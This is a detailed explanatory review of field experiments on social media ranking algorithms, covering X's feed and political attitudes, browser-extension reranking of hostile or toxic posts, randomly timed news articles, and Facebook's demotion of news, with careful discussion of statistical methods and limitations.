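The algorithm tilted the feed modestly towards conservative posts, though the average algorithmic feed in this largely Democratic sample still had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. It reduced news much more. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, which is expected when posts are ranked by predicted engagement.

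The feeds do not look like a simple filter bubble. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one, so they saw slightly more of the other side. Among Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The exception was activists, where the algorithm favoured each user's own side more strongly.

### Following as a way for effects to last

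Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm shows people posts by conservative activists, and that some people follow those activists and so keep seeing their posts after switching to a chronological feed. This would explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect on X, and perhaps also on Facebook. It might also explain why experiments in which people left Facebook altogether have sometimes found political effects, since people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow.

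The first evidence comes from 2,387 participants who let the researchers collect the accounts they followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. With 270 and 286 people in the two groups, the gap is about ten people. Follows of conservative activists rose by 0.18 SD, while follows of liberal activists and news outlets did not change detectably. That is curious because the algorithm had promoted liberal activists about as much as conservative ones in percentage points. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of account people followed.

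The researchers collected these lists only once, after the second survey, so they did not observe anyone adding an account. They inferred new follows by comparing the randomly assigned groups. This inference is valid for the groups as a whole if the assignment did not affect who shared a username.

The captured feeds provide a second piece of evidence. People who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed still had a chronological feed in the other tab, which the extension recorded. After adjusting for how much people had used X before, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in those chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). A check on the first survey showed no such gap before the experiment began. But if the 599 people who ran the extension the second time resembled the full sample,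 only about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the new following patterns lasted after people switched back to the chronological feed. The experiment did not test this, because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. It found that people who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of account, and that people who switched it on had followed new accounts, which would stay on their following lists if they switched back. Graham's claim is a reasonable inference from these findings, but a direct test would need a third stage in which people who had just switched the algorithm on turned it off again, followed by another survey some months later.

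The evidence is weaker for the last link, from following activists to changed opinions, because the researchers randomised the feed and not the follows. Posts in the feed might have made some users more conservative first, and those users might then have followed conservative activists as a result. Each probably strengthens the other, and these data can't separate the two effects.

Another, simpler contributor to the asymmetry is that the two switches did not change the feed in opposite ways. In the second round of captured feeds, switching the algorithm on raised the share of conservative content by 0.35 SD and cut posts from liberal news outlets by 0.43 SD. Switching it off brought back news from both sides and reduced posts from liberal activists, but left the conservative share about the same. Gauthier and colleagues advise caution with these figures because the sample was small.

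### Different people on different feeds

The most serious doubt is about comparing the two experiments. Random assignment guards against bias within each one, but the starting feed was not randomised. A real difference between the two effects could therefore mean that switching the algorithm on works differently from switching it off, or that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm from people who don't.

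People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated (63% against 56%) than those who started on the algorithmic feed, and they used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in these respects, and the results held. They also used the background data to predict who would start on the chronological feed. The people predicted to start there, whichever feed they actually had, did not react differently from the rest.

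These checks cover only what the surveys measured. In reactions collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra called the design robust but warned that personality or stronger ideological leanings might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. The researchers acknowledge this in the paper and give a desire for control as an example. Someone who has made an effort to avoid an algorithm might be unusually sensitive or unusually resistant to one.

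Many people who started the experiment on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, since Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016 and X made it the default. For them, the experiment measured the effect of returning to the algorithm rather than of "initial exposure" to it. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist in Madrid, points out that the study doesn't cover people new to the platform, who would be the natural group for a test of first exposure.

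The researchers report that the effects came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed. They also accept that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably, and this caveat deserves more weight than the finding. About 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, so splitting them by party leaves roughly 300 in each group. The effects on the two sides would have to differ by about 0.17 SD to be statistically distinguishable, which is more than the average effect. Democrats also had little room to change on one question, since very few of them thought investigating Trump was unacceptable.

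The results may also depend on when the experiment ran, which was the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. X could have changed its ranking during those weeks without the researchers knowing, a problem that later affected the Facebook results too. Because the researchers worked without X, the company had no role in the design, but they had to rely on self-reported compliance and a much smaller sample than Meta had supplied.

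Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the direction of the effect might be a by-product of ranking posts by the attention they attract. If the posts that drew the most reactions in 2023 were conservative, an algorithm built with no political aim would still have promoted them. In another country or another year, it might favour the other side. As with slanted search results, the study's design can't show whether the tilt was deliberate.

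### Users' values and the posts X promotes

Ziv Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of ranking for reactions more closely in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recorded the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and compared the posts the algorithm promoted with what the users said they valued in life. (Ziv Epstein is not the Robert Epstein of the search engine experiments.)

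The researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. Participants stated their own values, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then estimated which values made an available post from an account the person followed more likely to reach the "For you" feed. These estimates exclude posts that X added from accounts the person did not follow.

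The algorithm gave the largest boost to posts about tradition, security and following rules. It demoted posts about caring for others, concern for the wider world, and personal power and success. This resembles the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found, though a post can praise tradition without being political.

Ziv Epstein and colleagues measured alignment with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

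| Correlation with users' own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion by the algorithm | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | not given | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | not given | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | not given | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with users' values, with no difference between the parties. So people follow accounts that share their values, and the ranking then weakens that match somewhat. A feed can still fit the user's values when the promotion score is negative. If 40% of the posts from someone's followed accounts express caring and the algorithm cuts this to 35%, the promotion score for caring is negative, but caring may still be the most common value in the feed.

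The gap between the parties might appear even if X treats all users identically. The researchers appear to compare everyone with one common set of promotion scores. If so, X could look worse for Democrats simply because Republicans care more about tradition. In a repeat of the study, the score was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so the difference between the parties is more dependable than the claim that the algorithm works against both.

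The paper's explanation centres on replies. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them, and X's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. An angry reply could therefore lead the algorithm to show more annoying posts. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, summarised this as an algorithm that "mistakes outrage for interest". The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests, because the labelled data contain only 961 reactions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of reactions, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers call for an experiment to test the mechanism, and Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

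The results of an earlier audit are consistent with this. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological baseline. They found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, which users said made them feel worse.

Neither of these studies measured whether anyone's opinions changed. The work on values adds a possible reason a feed ranked for reactions could drift from what its users believe in without anyone at X intending it. It can't show that this drift caused the opinion shift Gauthier and colleagues measured a year earlier, when the algorithm may have been different.

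X has since changed the ranking again. Responding to the study in August 2026, Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, confirmed that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". According to Bier, X had started giving that prediction 15 times more weight the month before when the post came from a friend, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier published no data with the claim, but his account as an insider supports the idea that angry replies had been influencing what the feed showed.

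## Reordering feeds with a browser extension in the 2024 US election

Meta did not let outside academics design new kinds of feed, and the experiment on X could compare only the two feeds X already offers. A browser extension, a small program that runs in a web browser, avoids these limits by changing a feed after the platform sends it and before the user sees it. Two teams used extensions around the 2024 presidential election to test whether a less hostile or more constructive feed would improve Americans' feelings about the opposing party.

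### From X's server to the screen

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reorders X's "For you" feed. EurekAlert! compares it to an ad blocker because it doesn't need the platform's permission. The extension works in five steps.

1. When someone opens the feed, X sends the browser a batch of 35 posts, five of them ads. The extension intercepts the batch and forwards it to the researchers' server.
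2. A small language model picks out the political posts, which takes about half a second.
3. A larger model, GPT-3.5, answers eight yes-or-no questions about each political post. The number of yeses is the post's score.
4. The server moves every post with a score of 4 or more down the feed. The drop is the post's position times its score times ten, so a post in third place with a score of 5 falls 150 places.
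5. The extension gives the browser the new order, and the browser displays it as if it had come from X.

The extension added about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. The control group's posts went through the same process but kept their original order, so both groups had the same delay. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed to Northeastern University that they had not removed anything. But half the participants saw fewer than 94 posts a day, so few would have scrolled far enough to find a post that had dropped 150 places.

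The eight questions, taken from earlier research on threats to democracy, are whether a post expresses support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, dislike of the other party, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, or a biased reading of political facts. The last five are broad enough that a post can score 4 by being contemptuous, without supporting anything undemocratic.

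Piccardi and colleagues tested the political filter on 300 posts labelled by people and found an F1 of 0.91. For the eight questions, they relied on an earlier study in which a language model agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Labelling errors matter less here than in the study of mpox frames, because the outcomes come from surveys. If the model mislabels a post, the extension moves the wrong post, which changes the treatment but does not bias the comparison between groups.

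### Ten days on X

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024. During screening, the extension scrolled through about 180 posts in each volunteer's feed. The researchers invited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of the volunteers. The rest agreed to use X every day, only in a desktop browser, for $20. Of 1,662 who qualified and completed the opening survey, 1,256 finished the study, two-thirds of them Democrats.

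Everyone had an unaltered feed for the first three days. The next seven days were the treatment period for two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension demoted hostile posts. In the other, with 529, it inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants from the same party.

At the start, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed. Demoting these posts cut the number people saw by 91%, and inserting more raised it by 23%.

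The main outcome was a feeling thermometer, on which participants rated the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) before the experiment and again the day after it ended. They also answered shorter questions inside the feed, on yellow posts with a slider. The extension put these questions where a hostile post had been or would have been, so people in the control group of the demotion experiment answered just after seeing a hostile post.

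| Effect compared with control group, in points out of 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards opposing party, day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards opposing party, in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

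The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The estimates for the day after cover only the 622 and 468 people who had also answered an in-feed question about the parties. Including everyone who finished gives slightly smaller effects, +1.9 and −2.2.

The two effects were surprisingly close in size, given how much the changes in exposure differed. If warmth changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts, a 23% increase would have about a quarter of the effect of a 91% cut, or roughly half a degree. The interval includes half a degree, so the similarity may be due to chance. The inserted posts may also have had unusually strong effects, since the software picked them from the 100 highest-scoring posts available.

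As in the search engine experiments, participants could have guessed the study's purpose and answered accordingly, but this is unlikely to explain the results. When the researchers asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and the percentage was almost the same in every group.

The researchers surveyed no one later than the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the extra warmth lasted a week. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey. But in that survey, people reported how often they had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, not how they felt at that moment, so their answers can't show how fast the feelings faded.

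If the people excluded at screening had too little hostility in their feeds for demotion to make any difference, the average effect on everyone screened would be about 0.735 × 2.1 = 1.5 degrees.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents. Expert judges helped choose three entries, and the organisers added two algorithms based on Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for qualities such as toxicity or compassion. They randomly assigned participants to one of the five algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

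| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarization index, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 (−0.05 to 0.02) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 (−0.08 to −0.01) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.06 to 0.02) |
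| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 (−0.05 to 0.02) |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 (−0.08 to −0.01) |
| All five together | | −0.027 (−0.05 to −0.003) |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The affective polarization index combines thermometer ratings of both parties with answers about how comfortable people would be having friends from each.

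The classifiers varied in quality. Stray and colleagues dropped a Perspective score for "nuance" after finding that it mostly measured the length of a comment. They did not systematically check the language model's judgements of what both parties would value. The small estimate for Diverse Approval could therefore mean that the idea doesn't work, or that the software picked the wrong posts.

### Difference-in-differences and pooling

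Stray and colleagues estimated the effects with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose the gap between people's ratings of the two parties rises from 40 to 43 points in the control group as the election approaches, and from 41 to 42.5 in a treated group. The gap grew by 1.5 points in the treated group and 3 in the control group, so the effect is −1.5 points. The algorithm reduced polarization relative to the control group, even though polarization rose in both groups.

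In an observational study, this method depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable here. Subtracting each person's starting answer also removes large, stable differences between people, which makes the estimate more precise.

The researchers decided in advance to pool the five algorithms. The pooled comparison can detect smaller effects because its standard error is 0.012 SD, compared with 0.017 to 0.019 SD for each algorithm separately. But it measures only the average effect of these five algorithms. If one algorithm lowered polarization by 0.135 SD and the others did nothing, the pooled effect would also be 0.027 SD.

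Two of the five algorithms had statistically significant effects on their own, but this does not show that they work better than the others. The best and worst estimates differ by only 0.033 SD, less than two standard errors of the difference. The experiment was too small to rank the algorithms, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

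### Who stayed, and for how long

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey. The researchers wanted Chrome users for whom at least 30% of social media use was on a computer. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and the sample is the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the opening survey.

The analysis excluded people who removed the extension within a week. This does not bias the comparison, because all participants kept their ordinary feeds for at least the first 14 days, so the new rankings could not have caused anyone to remove the extension that early. However, the exclusion limits the results to people willing to keep research software on their computers. Changing the cut-off to two days or two weeks hardly altered the polarization estimate.

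Missing surveys are a bigger limitation. The opening survey had 16,823 responses, the one just before the election 5,700, and the one just before the January inauguration 3,739. Only 53% of the final sample of 9,386 people completed at least one of the two later surveys. Change can't be measured for the rest, so the polarization estimate depends on about 5,000 people. Completion rates differed by only 0.3 percentage points between treated and control participants, which makes serious bias less likely, but we don't know how the people who left would have answered.

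The study ran for six months, but by the last survey people had had the new rankings for only about three to four and a half months. The two Perspective algorithms started on 6 September. The other three started on 5 or 6 October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. Many of the answers came from the pre-election survey, when some of the Facebook changes were barely a week old. The researchers suggest that the effects had probably settled by the end, because users usually take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. The pooled estimate averages both surveys, so it can't be used to confirm this.

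### Ten primary outcomes

Before the experiment, Stray and colleagues listed ten primary outcomes. They later merged two about people's experiences on the platforms into one index. They found significant changes in polarization, those experiences and time spent, but not in empathy for the other side, well-being, political knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for violence.

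With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40%. The polarization estimate is 2.25 standard errors from zero, a p-value of about 0.024. It would not pass the simplest correction for ten tests, which requires 0.005. However, four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce polarization, so this outcome arguably deserves more weight than the others. All five estimates also point the same way, although they share a control group and so are not independent. The evidence for a small reduction in polarization is reasonable but not strong.

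Small effects are also possible for the outcomes that showed no detectable change. For political knowledge, the interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.07 SD. The estimate for Add News was slightly negative and even less precise, although Add News might have been expected to raise knowledge.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, and this effect would remain significant after the correction. It came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts they might have wanted.

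### Did people spend less time on the platforms?

The researchers report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 2 on Reddit while the extension was recording, so these are changes of roughly 7% to 11%.

These figures are meant to cover all five algorithms, but they match the separate estimates for the two Perspective algorithms to within 0.001 minutes on every platform. This is probably because the regression compares people who joined on the same date, using data from the same calendar day and the same number of days from their start of treatment. The researchers gave the control group the earliest start date, so the three algorithms that began a month later had almost no matching controls. The polarization estimate used a simpler regression and does not have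 this problem.

A simple average of the five estimates gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. On X, four of the five rankings increased time spent, while Diverse Approval reduced it by half a minute a day. The experiment shows that a more constructive ranking need not drive people off a platform, but it doesn't establish that such a ranking generally increases use.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X either. In their demotion experiment, the treated group averaged 42 minutes a day, about 10% less than the control group's 47. A company would care about a drop of that size, but the experiment was too small to determine whether the difference was real.

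### Comparing the two experiments

| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Hostile political posts, moved down or added | Mostly constructive posts or news, moved up or added |
| Platforms | X | Facebook, X and Reddit |
| Desktop time per day | About 44 minutes | About 8.5 minutes |
| Treatment before last survey | 7 days | About 3 to 4.5 months |
| Sample | 1,256 Democrats and Republicans with political feeds | 9,386 desktop users, about 5,000 with a later survey |
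| Main measure of polarization | Warmth towards the opposing party | Gap between feelings towards the two parties |

Piccardi and colleagues therefore gave a stronger daily dose to people with more political feeds, for a much shorter time. In the longer experiment, more than half the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media, so the extension probably missed most of what they saw, especially on phones. Stray and colleagues argue that changing phone feeds as well would produce a larger effect. This is plausible, but the effect may not grow in proportion to the extra minutes, because people may read differently on a phone and a second hour may add less than the first.

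It is also uncertain whether the result applies equally to all three platforms. Among participants who had not used X before treatment, the polarization estimate was −0.015 SD, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.02, which is compatible with both the full effect and no effect.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point fall on the thermometer with the 2.1 points in the earlier experiment, and suggest that the findings may be replicable. However, the 2.1 points are a rise in warmth towards the opposing party, whereas the 1.5 points are a narrowing of the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. About half of the change in the wider index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Warmth towards the opposing party rose by only 0.025 SD, which was not significant.

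The team's summary attributes the contrast with the Facebook experiments to differences between the algorithms. That may be right, but the Facebook experiments may also have been too imprecise to detect a small effect. The experiment on like-minded sources ruled out only effects of about 0.12 SD or more, so it could easily have missed one of 0.03 SD. The null result for polarization on X had a margin of about 0.035 SD, so that experiment could also have missed an effect of 0.03 SD.

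### Two and a half years of polarization?

The gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades. Stray and colleagues divide their effect of 1.5 points by this rate and describe it as equal to about two and a half years of rising polarization. Piccardi and colleagues make a similar comparison and get three years for showing people fewer hostile posts and 3.6 years for showing them more.

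The comparison makes an unfamiliar scale easier to grasp, but it makes a small effect sound large because the yearly trend is slow. The average gap in the longer experiment was 40 points, so 1.5 points is less than 4% of it. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1, or from five years of reversal to none.

These experiments measured differences during treatment or a day later, whereas a national trend is a lasting change in a whole population. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly one-off exercises, narrowed the gap by an average of 5.4 points. By the same arithmetic, that equals nine years of polarization, but the team notes in its summary that such effects wear off.

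The researchers' better argument is that small effects could matter if a platform kept a new ranking running indefinitely, particularly if less hostile feeds changed what people posted, which would require changing the ranking across the whole platform. That is a reason to test a permanent change, but the experiment doesn't show that the effect would accumulate.

### Hiding toxic posts altogether

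A third set of experiments used an extension to hide toxic posts instead of moving them. In summer 2022, researchers recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube for a six-week trial. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), by one of the researchers, explains that the extension hid anything with a toxicity score of at least 0.2, which means that an estimated two in ten people or more would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The trial's paper, *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, reports that this reduced the time users spent and the number of ads they saw. Hiding toxic posts can therefore cost a platform money.

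*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether hiding toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit made people feel better. The researchers ran one wave during the 2024 campaign and another in 2025, and used a stricter standard for toxicity, a score of 0.33. Some of the control group saw every post. For the rest, the extension hid a similar number of posts at random, to separate the effect of hiding toxic posts from the effect of hiding posts in general.

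The filter cut toxic posts from 7.8% of what people saw to almost none. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD higher in the treated group than in the control group (interval about 0.05 to 0.25). The share with at least moderate symptoms of either was 12 percentage points higher. Hiding posts at random had no detectable effect.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that toxic posts are often part of social life online, so hiding them cuts people off from what their friends and allies are arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal contacts. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. The researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first wave's six-week survey, so the loneliness estimate is based on fewer people.

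The result is hard to reconcile with the other two experiments. Piccardi and colleagues found less anger and sadness in the feed when they demoted hostile posts. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being with the algorithm that moved toxic posts down, and their interval of about ±0.05 SD makes a decline of 0.15 SD unlikely. The measures differ, since the well-being questions cover feeling cheerful or rested and the symptom scales cover problems such as worry or poor sleep. Users can also still see a post that has been moved down, but not one that has been hidden.

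Drop-out could be another reason, since the researchers analysed only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled in the mental health study. Treatment began immediately, so the filter could have influenced who left early, unlike in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They found no difference in drop-out between the groups, but with more than half the participants missing, the result needs repeating before anyone treats it as a known downside of moderation.

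The mental health paper contains no results on polarization. The same participants also answered political questions for a separate study, which its registry entry lists as in development (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024, *Social Media Toxicity and Political Attitudes*).

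## Shifts in public attention: randomly timed news stories and Facebook's demotion of news

The browser extensions changed the feeds of a few thousand volunteers, which is too few to change what a whole country talks about. Communication researchers use the term agenda setting for the news media's influence on which issues the public considers important. A feed algorithm could have a similar influence if it showed everybody more or less of a topic.

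News coverage and public discussion usually rise and fall together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Suppose a hospital scandal breaks in half of all weeks. In those weeks, newspapers publish ten articles about hospitals and people write 1,000 posts on the subject. In the other weeks, newspapers publish four articles and people write 400 posts. The scandals could explain the whole difference of six articles and 600 posts, even if no article ever prompted anyone to post.

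### A coin toss for each pair of weeks

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, got around this problem by deciding at random when articles appeared. They recruited 48 US news outlets, most of them small, and 33 took part in the final experiments, including The Nation, The Progressive and High Country News. Each experiment had five steps.

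1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion.
2. Between two and five outlets volunteered, agreed on a narrower subject within that area, and each prepared an article.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in the area. They would not have used a week when the president was due to give a speech on immigration, for example.
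4. They tossed a coin to decide in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish, usually on a Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.
5. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area over six days in each week.

Editors kept control of what they published. The researchers could reject a subject outside the policy area, and an outlet could withdraw, but only before the coin toss. If outlets could have withdrawn afterwards, they might have dropped out whenever a big story broke in their assigned week, leaving the treated weeks unusually quiet. Editors had to choose stories that would still be worth printing a week later, so the results do not cover breaking news.

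The coin toss makes a surprise event equally likely to fall in the treated week or the control week. Because the two weeks are neighbours, seasons and long-term trends add little noise. The outlets mostly kept to the agreement, publishing an average of 10.7 articles on the policy area in treated weeks and 7.7 in control weeks.

Treating the whole country at once also avoids a problem with experiments on individuals. If the researchers had shown the articles to a random half of Twitter users, those users' posts would have reached the other half. Instead, everyone was in the treated group one week and the control group the other. When the treated week came first, discussion could still have continued into the control week, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. But page views of the articles fell by 96% from the first day to the sixth, so probably little discussion carried over.

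### Finding the posts

King and colleagues had access to all public tweets and selected relevant ones by keyword. For immigration, they might start with "immigration" and "immigrant", read the matching posts, and add other words that people used. An algorithm suggested further keywords, because people working alone nearly always miss important ones.

Research assistants then sorted about 1,000 posts in each policy area into four categories: agreeing with the position of the published articles, disagreeing, neutral and off-topic. Software used these examples to estimate how many of the remaining posts fell into each category. The assistants' agreement with the researchers during training was almost always well above 70%. As with the mpox frames, this percentage can overstate how reliable the sorting is if one category is very common.

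### A 10% rise with a wide margin

The experiments ran from October 2014 to March 2016. King and colleagues report that a set of articles led, on average, to 13,166 additional posts in its policy area, equal to 62.7% of one day's volume. Spread over the six days, this is a rise of about 10%.

The researchers did not publish ordinary confidence intervals for most results because they let the results determine when to stop. Each experiment was expensive, so they added more only until the effect was statistically significant at three sample sizes in a row, and ended with 35. An estimate that has only just become significant has a 95% interval that barely excludes zero, so they describe a rough interval from about zero to twice the estimate. Here, that is between almost no additional posts and about 26,000.

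Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. To measure this risk, King and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of experiments in which the articles had no effect. Under their stopping rule, fewer than 5% of the sets produced a false positive, so the evidence for some effect is reasonably good. The size of the effect is less certain, because studies that stop at a significant result tend to overestimate it.

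The results also varied widely between experiments. On the first day, the median experiment had only about 5% more posts in the treated week than in the control week. In one experiment, the treated week had ten times as many posts as the control week, and in another it had 71% fewer. Leaving out any single outlet hardly changed the average effect, so it does not depend on one popular publication. But most sets of articles probably had a much smaller effect than the average.

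Only about 570 of the additional posts concerned the specific subjects of the articles, while the other 12,600 or so were about the wider policy area. As the researchers suggest, an article about a protest over an immigration bill could well start a broader argument about immigration. But the increase in posts on the specific subjects is easier to trace to the articles, and it was proportionally much larger, at 454% on the first day.

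The balance of opinion moved by about 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. This result is weaker because it was not significant on the first day and became significant only when the researchers tested five or six days together.

It also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. If 1,000 posts split evenly for and against a policy, and an article prompts 100 more, 75 of them in favour, the share in favour rises from 50% to 52.3% even if no one's views have changed. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four later experiments with a large German news site that did measure individual views. Whether readers saw true or fabricated news made a large difference to their factual knowledge but almost none to their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

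### Using random weeks to test an algorithm

King and colleagues tested the effect of publishing news stories, not the effect of an algorithm. But their design could also show what happens when everyone's feed changes, which the 2020 Facebook experiment could not. A platform could randomly choose one week in every two to demote news for a whole country, then compare what people post about in the two weeks.

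Two difficulties would remain. An algorithm's effects may outlast the week, for example if people follow new accounts, as they appear to have done on X. Precise estimates would also be hard to get, because each week counts as one observation even if it affects millions of people. Halving the width of King and colleagues' interval would take about four times as many experiments, or 140 pairs of weeks. Running them one after another would take more than five years, though a platform could shorten this by testing several countries at once.

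### Before and after Facebook demoted news

In February 2021, Facebook announced that it would test showing people less political content. It expanded the tests over the following year, applied the change worldwide in July 2022, and announced its end in January 2025. Facebook did not randomise the timing of the worldwide change.

Researchers often study such a change with an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the data from before the change, extend it, and measure how far the later data depart from it:

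*y*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × (*t* − *T*)

*y* is the outcome in week *t*, and *T* is the week of the change. *D* is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The old trend is *a* + *b* × *t*, the sudden jump is *c*, and the change in slope is *d*. If *c* is −200 reactions and *d* is −5 reactions per week, the outcome ten weeks after the change is 250 reactions below the old trend.

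The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the change. That is doubtful here, because the tests began soon after a presidential election, when interest in news would probably have fallen anyway. A comparison series can help by tracking a second outcome that the change should not affect but that other events affect in the same way.

In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, researchers at the University of Warsaw compared 40 US news organisations with 21 non-news pages, including Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. They collected 5.2 million news posts and about 400,000 non-news posts from January 2016 to February 2025, along with the number of reactions, such as likes, that each received. They divided the nine years into 12 periods and estimated the average reactions per post in each.

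| Period | Reactions per news post | Reactions per non-news post |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 – February 2021 | 2,395 | 4,438 |
| March – July 2021 | 1,966 | 3,949 |
| July 2021 – April 2022 | 1,783 | 4,272 |
| April – October 2022 | 1,180 | 6,385 |
| October 2022 – July 2023 | 835 | 5,477 |
| July 2023 – March 2024 | 517 | 7,879 |
| March – December 2024 | 649 | 7,691 |
| December 2024 – February 2025 | 1,200 | 8,153 |

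From the first row to the low point in 2023–24, reactions to news fell by 78%, while reactions to non-news posts rose by 78%. The first row is an unusual starting point because it covers a pandemic, an election and Facebook's temporary changes of 2020. Compared with the average for 2016 to early 2021, reactions to news still fell by 76% (95% confidence interval 66% to 83%).

To estimate the effect of each change, the researchers used a version of difference-in-differences that compares ratios:

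effect = (news after / news before) / (non-news after / non-news before)

In spring 2022, reactions to news posts fell 34%, while reactions to non-news posts rose 49%. News posts therefore got 56% fewer reactions than if they had followed the same trend as non-news pages (0.66/1.49 = 0.44), with a wide interval of 10% to 78% fewer. The estimate for summer 2023 is nearly the same, at 57% fewer.

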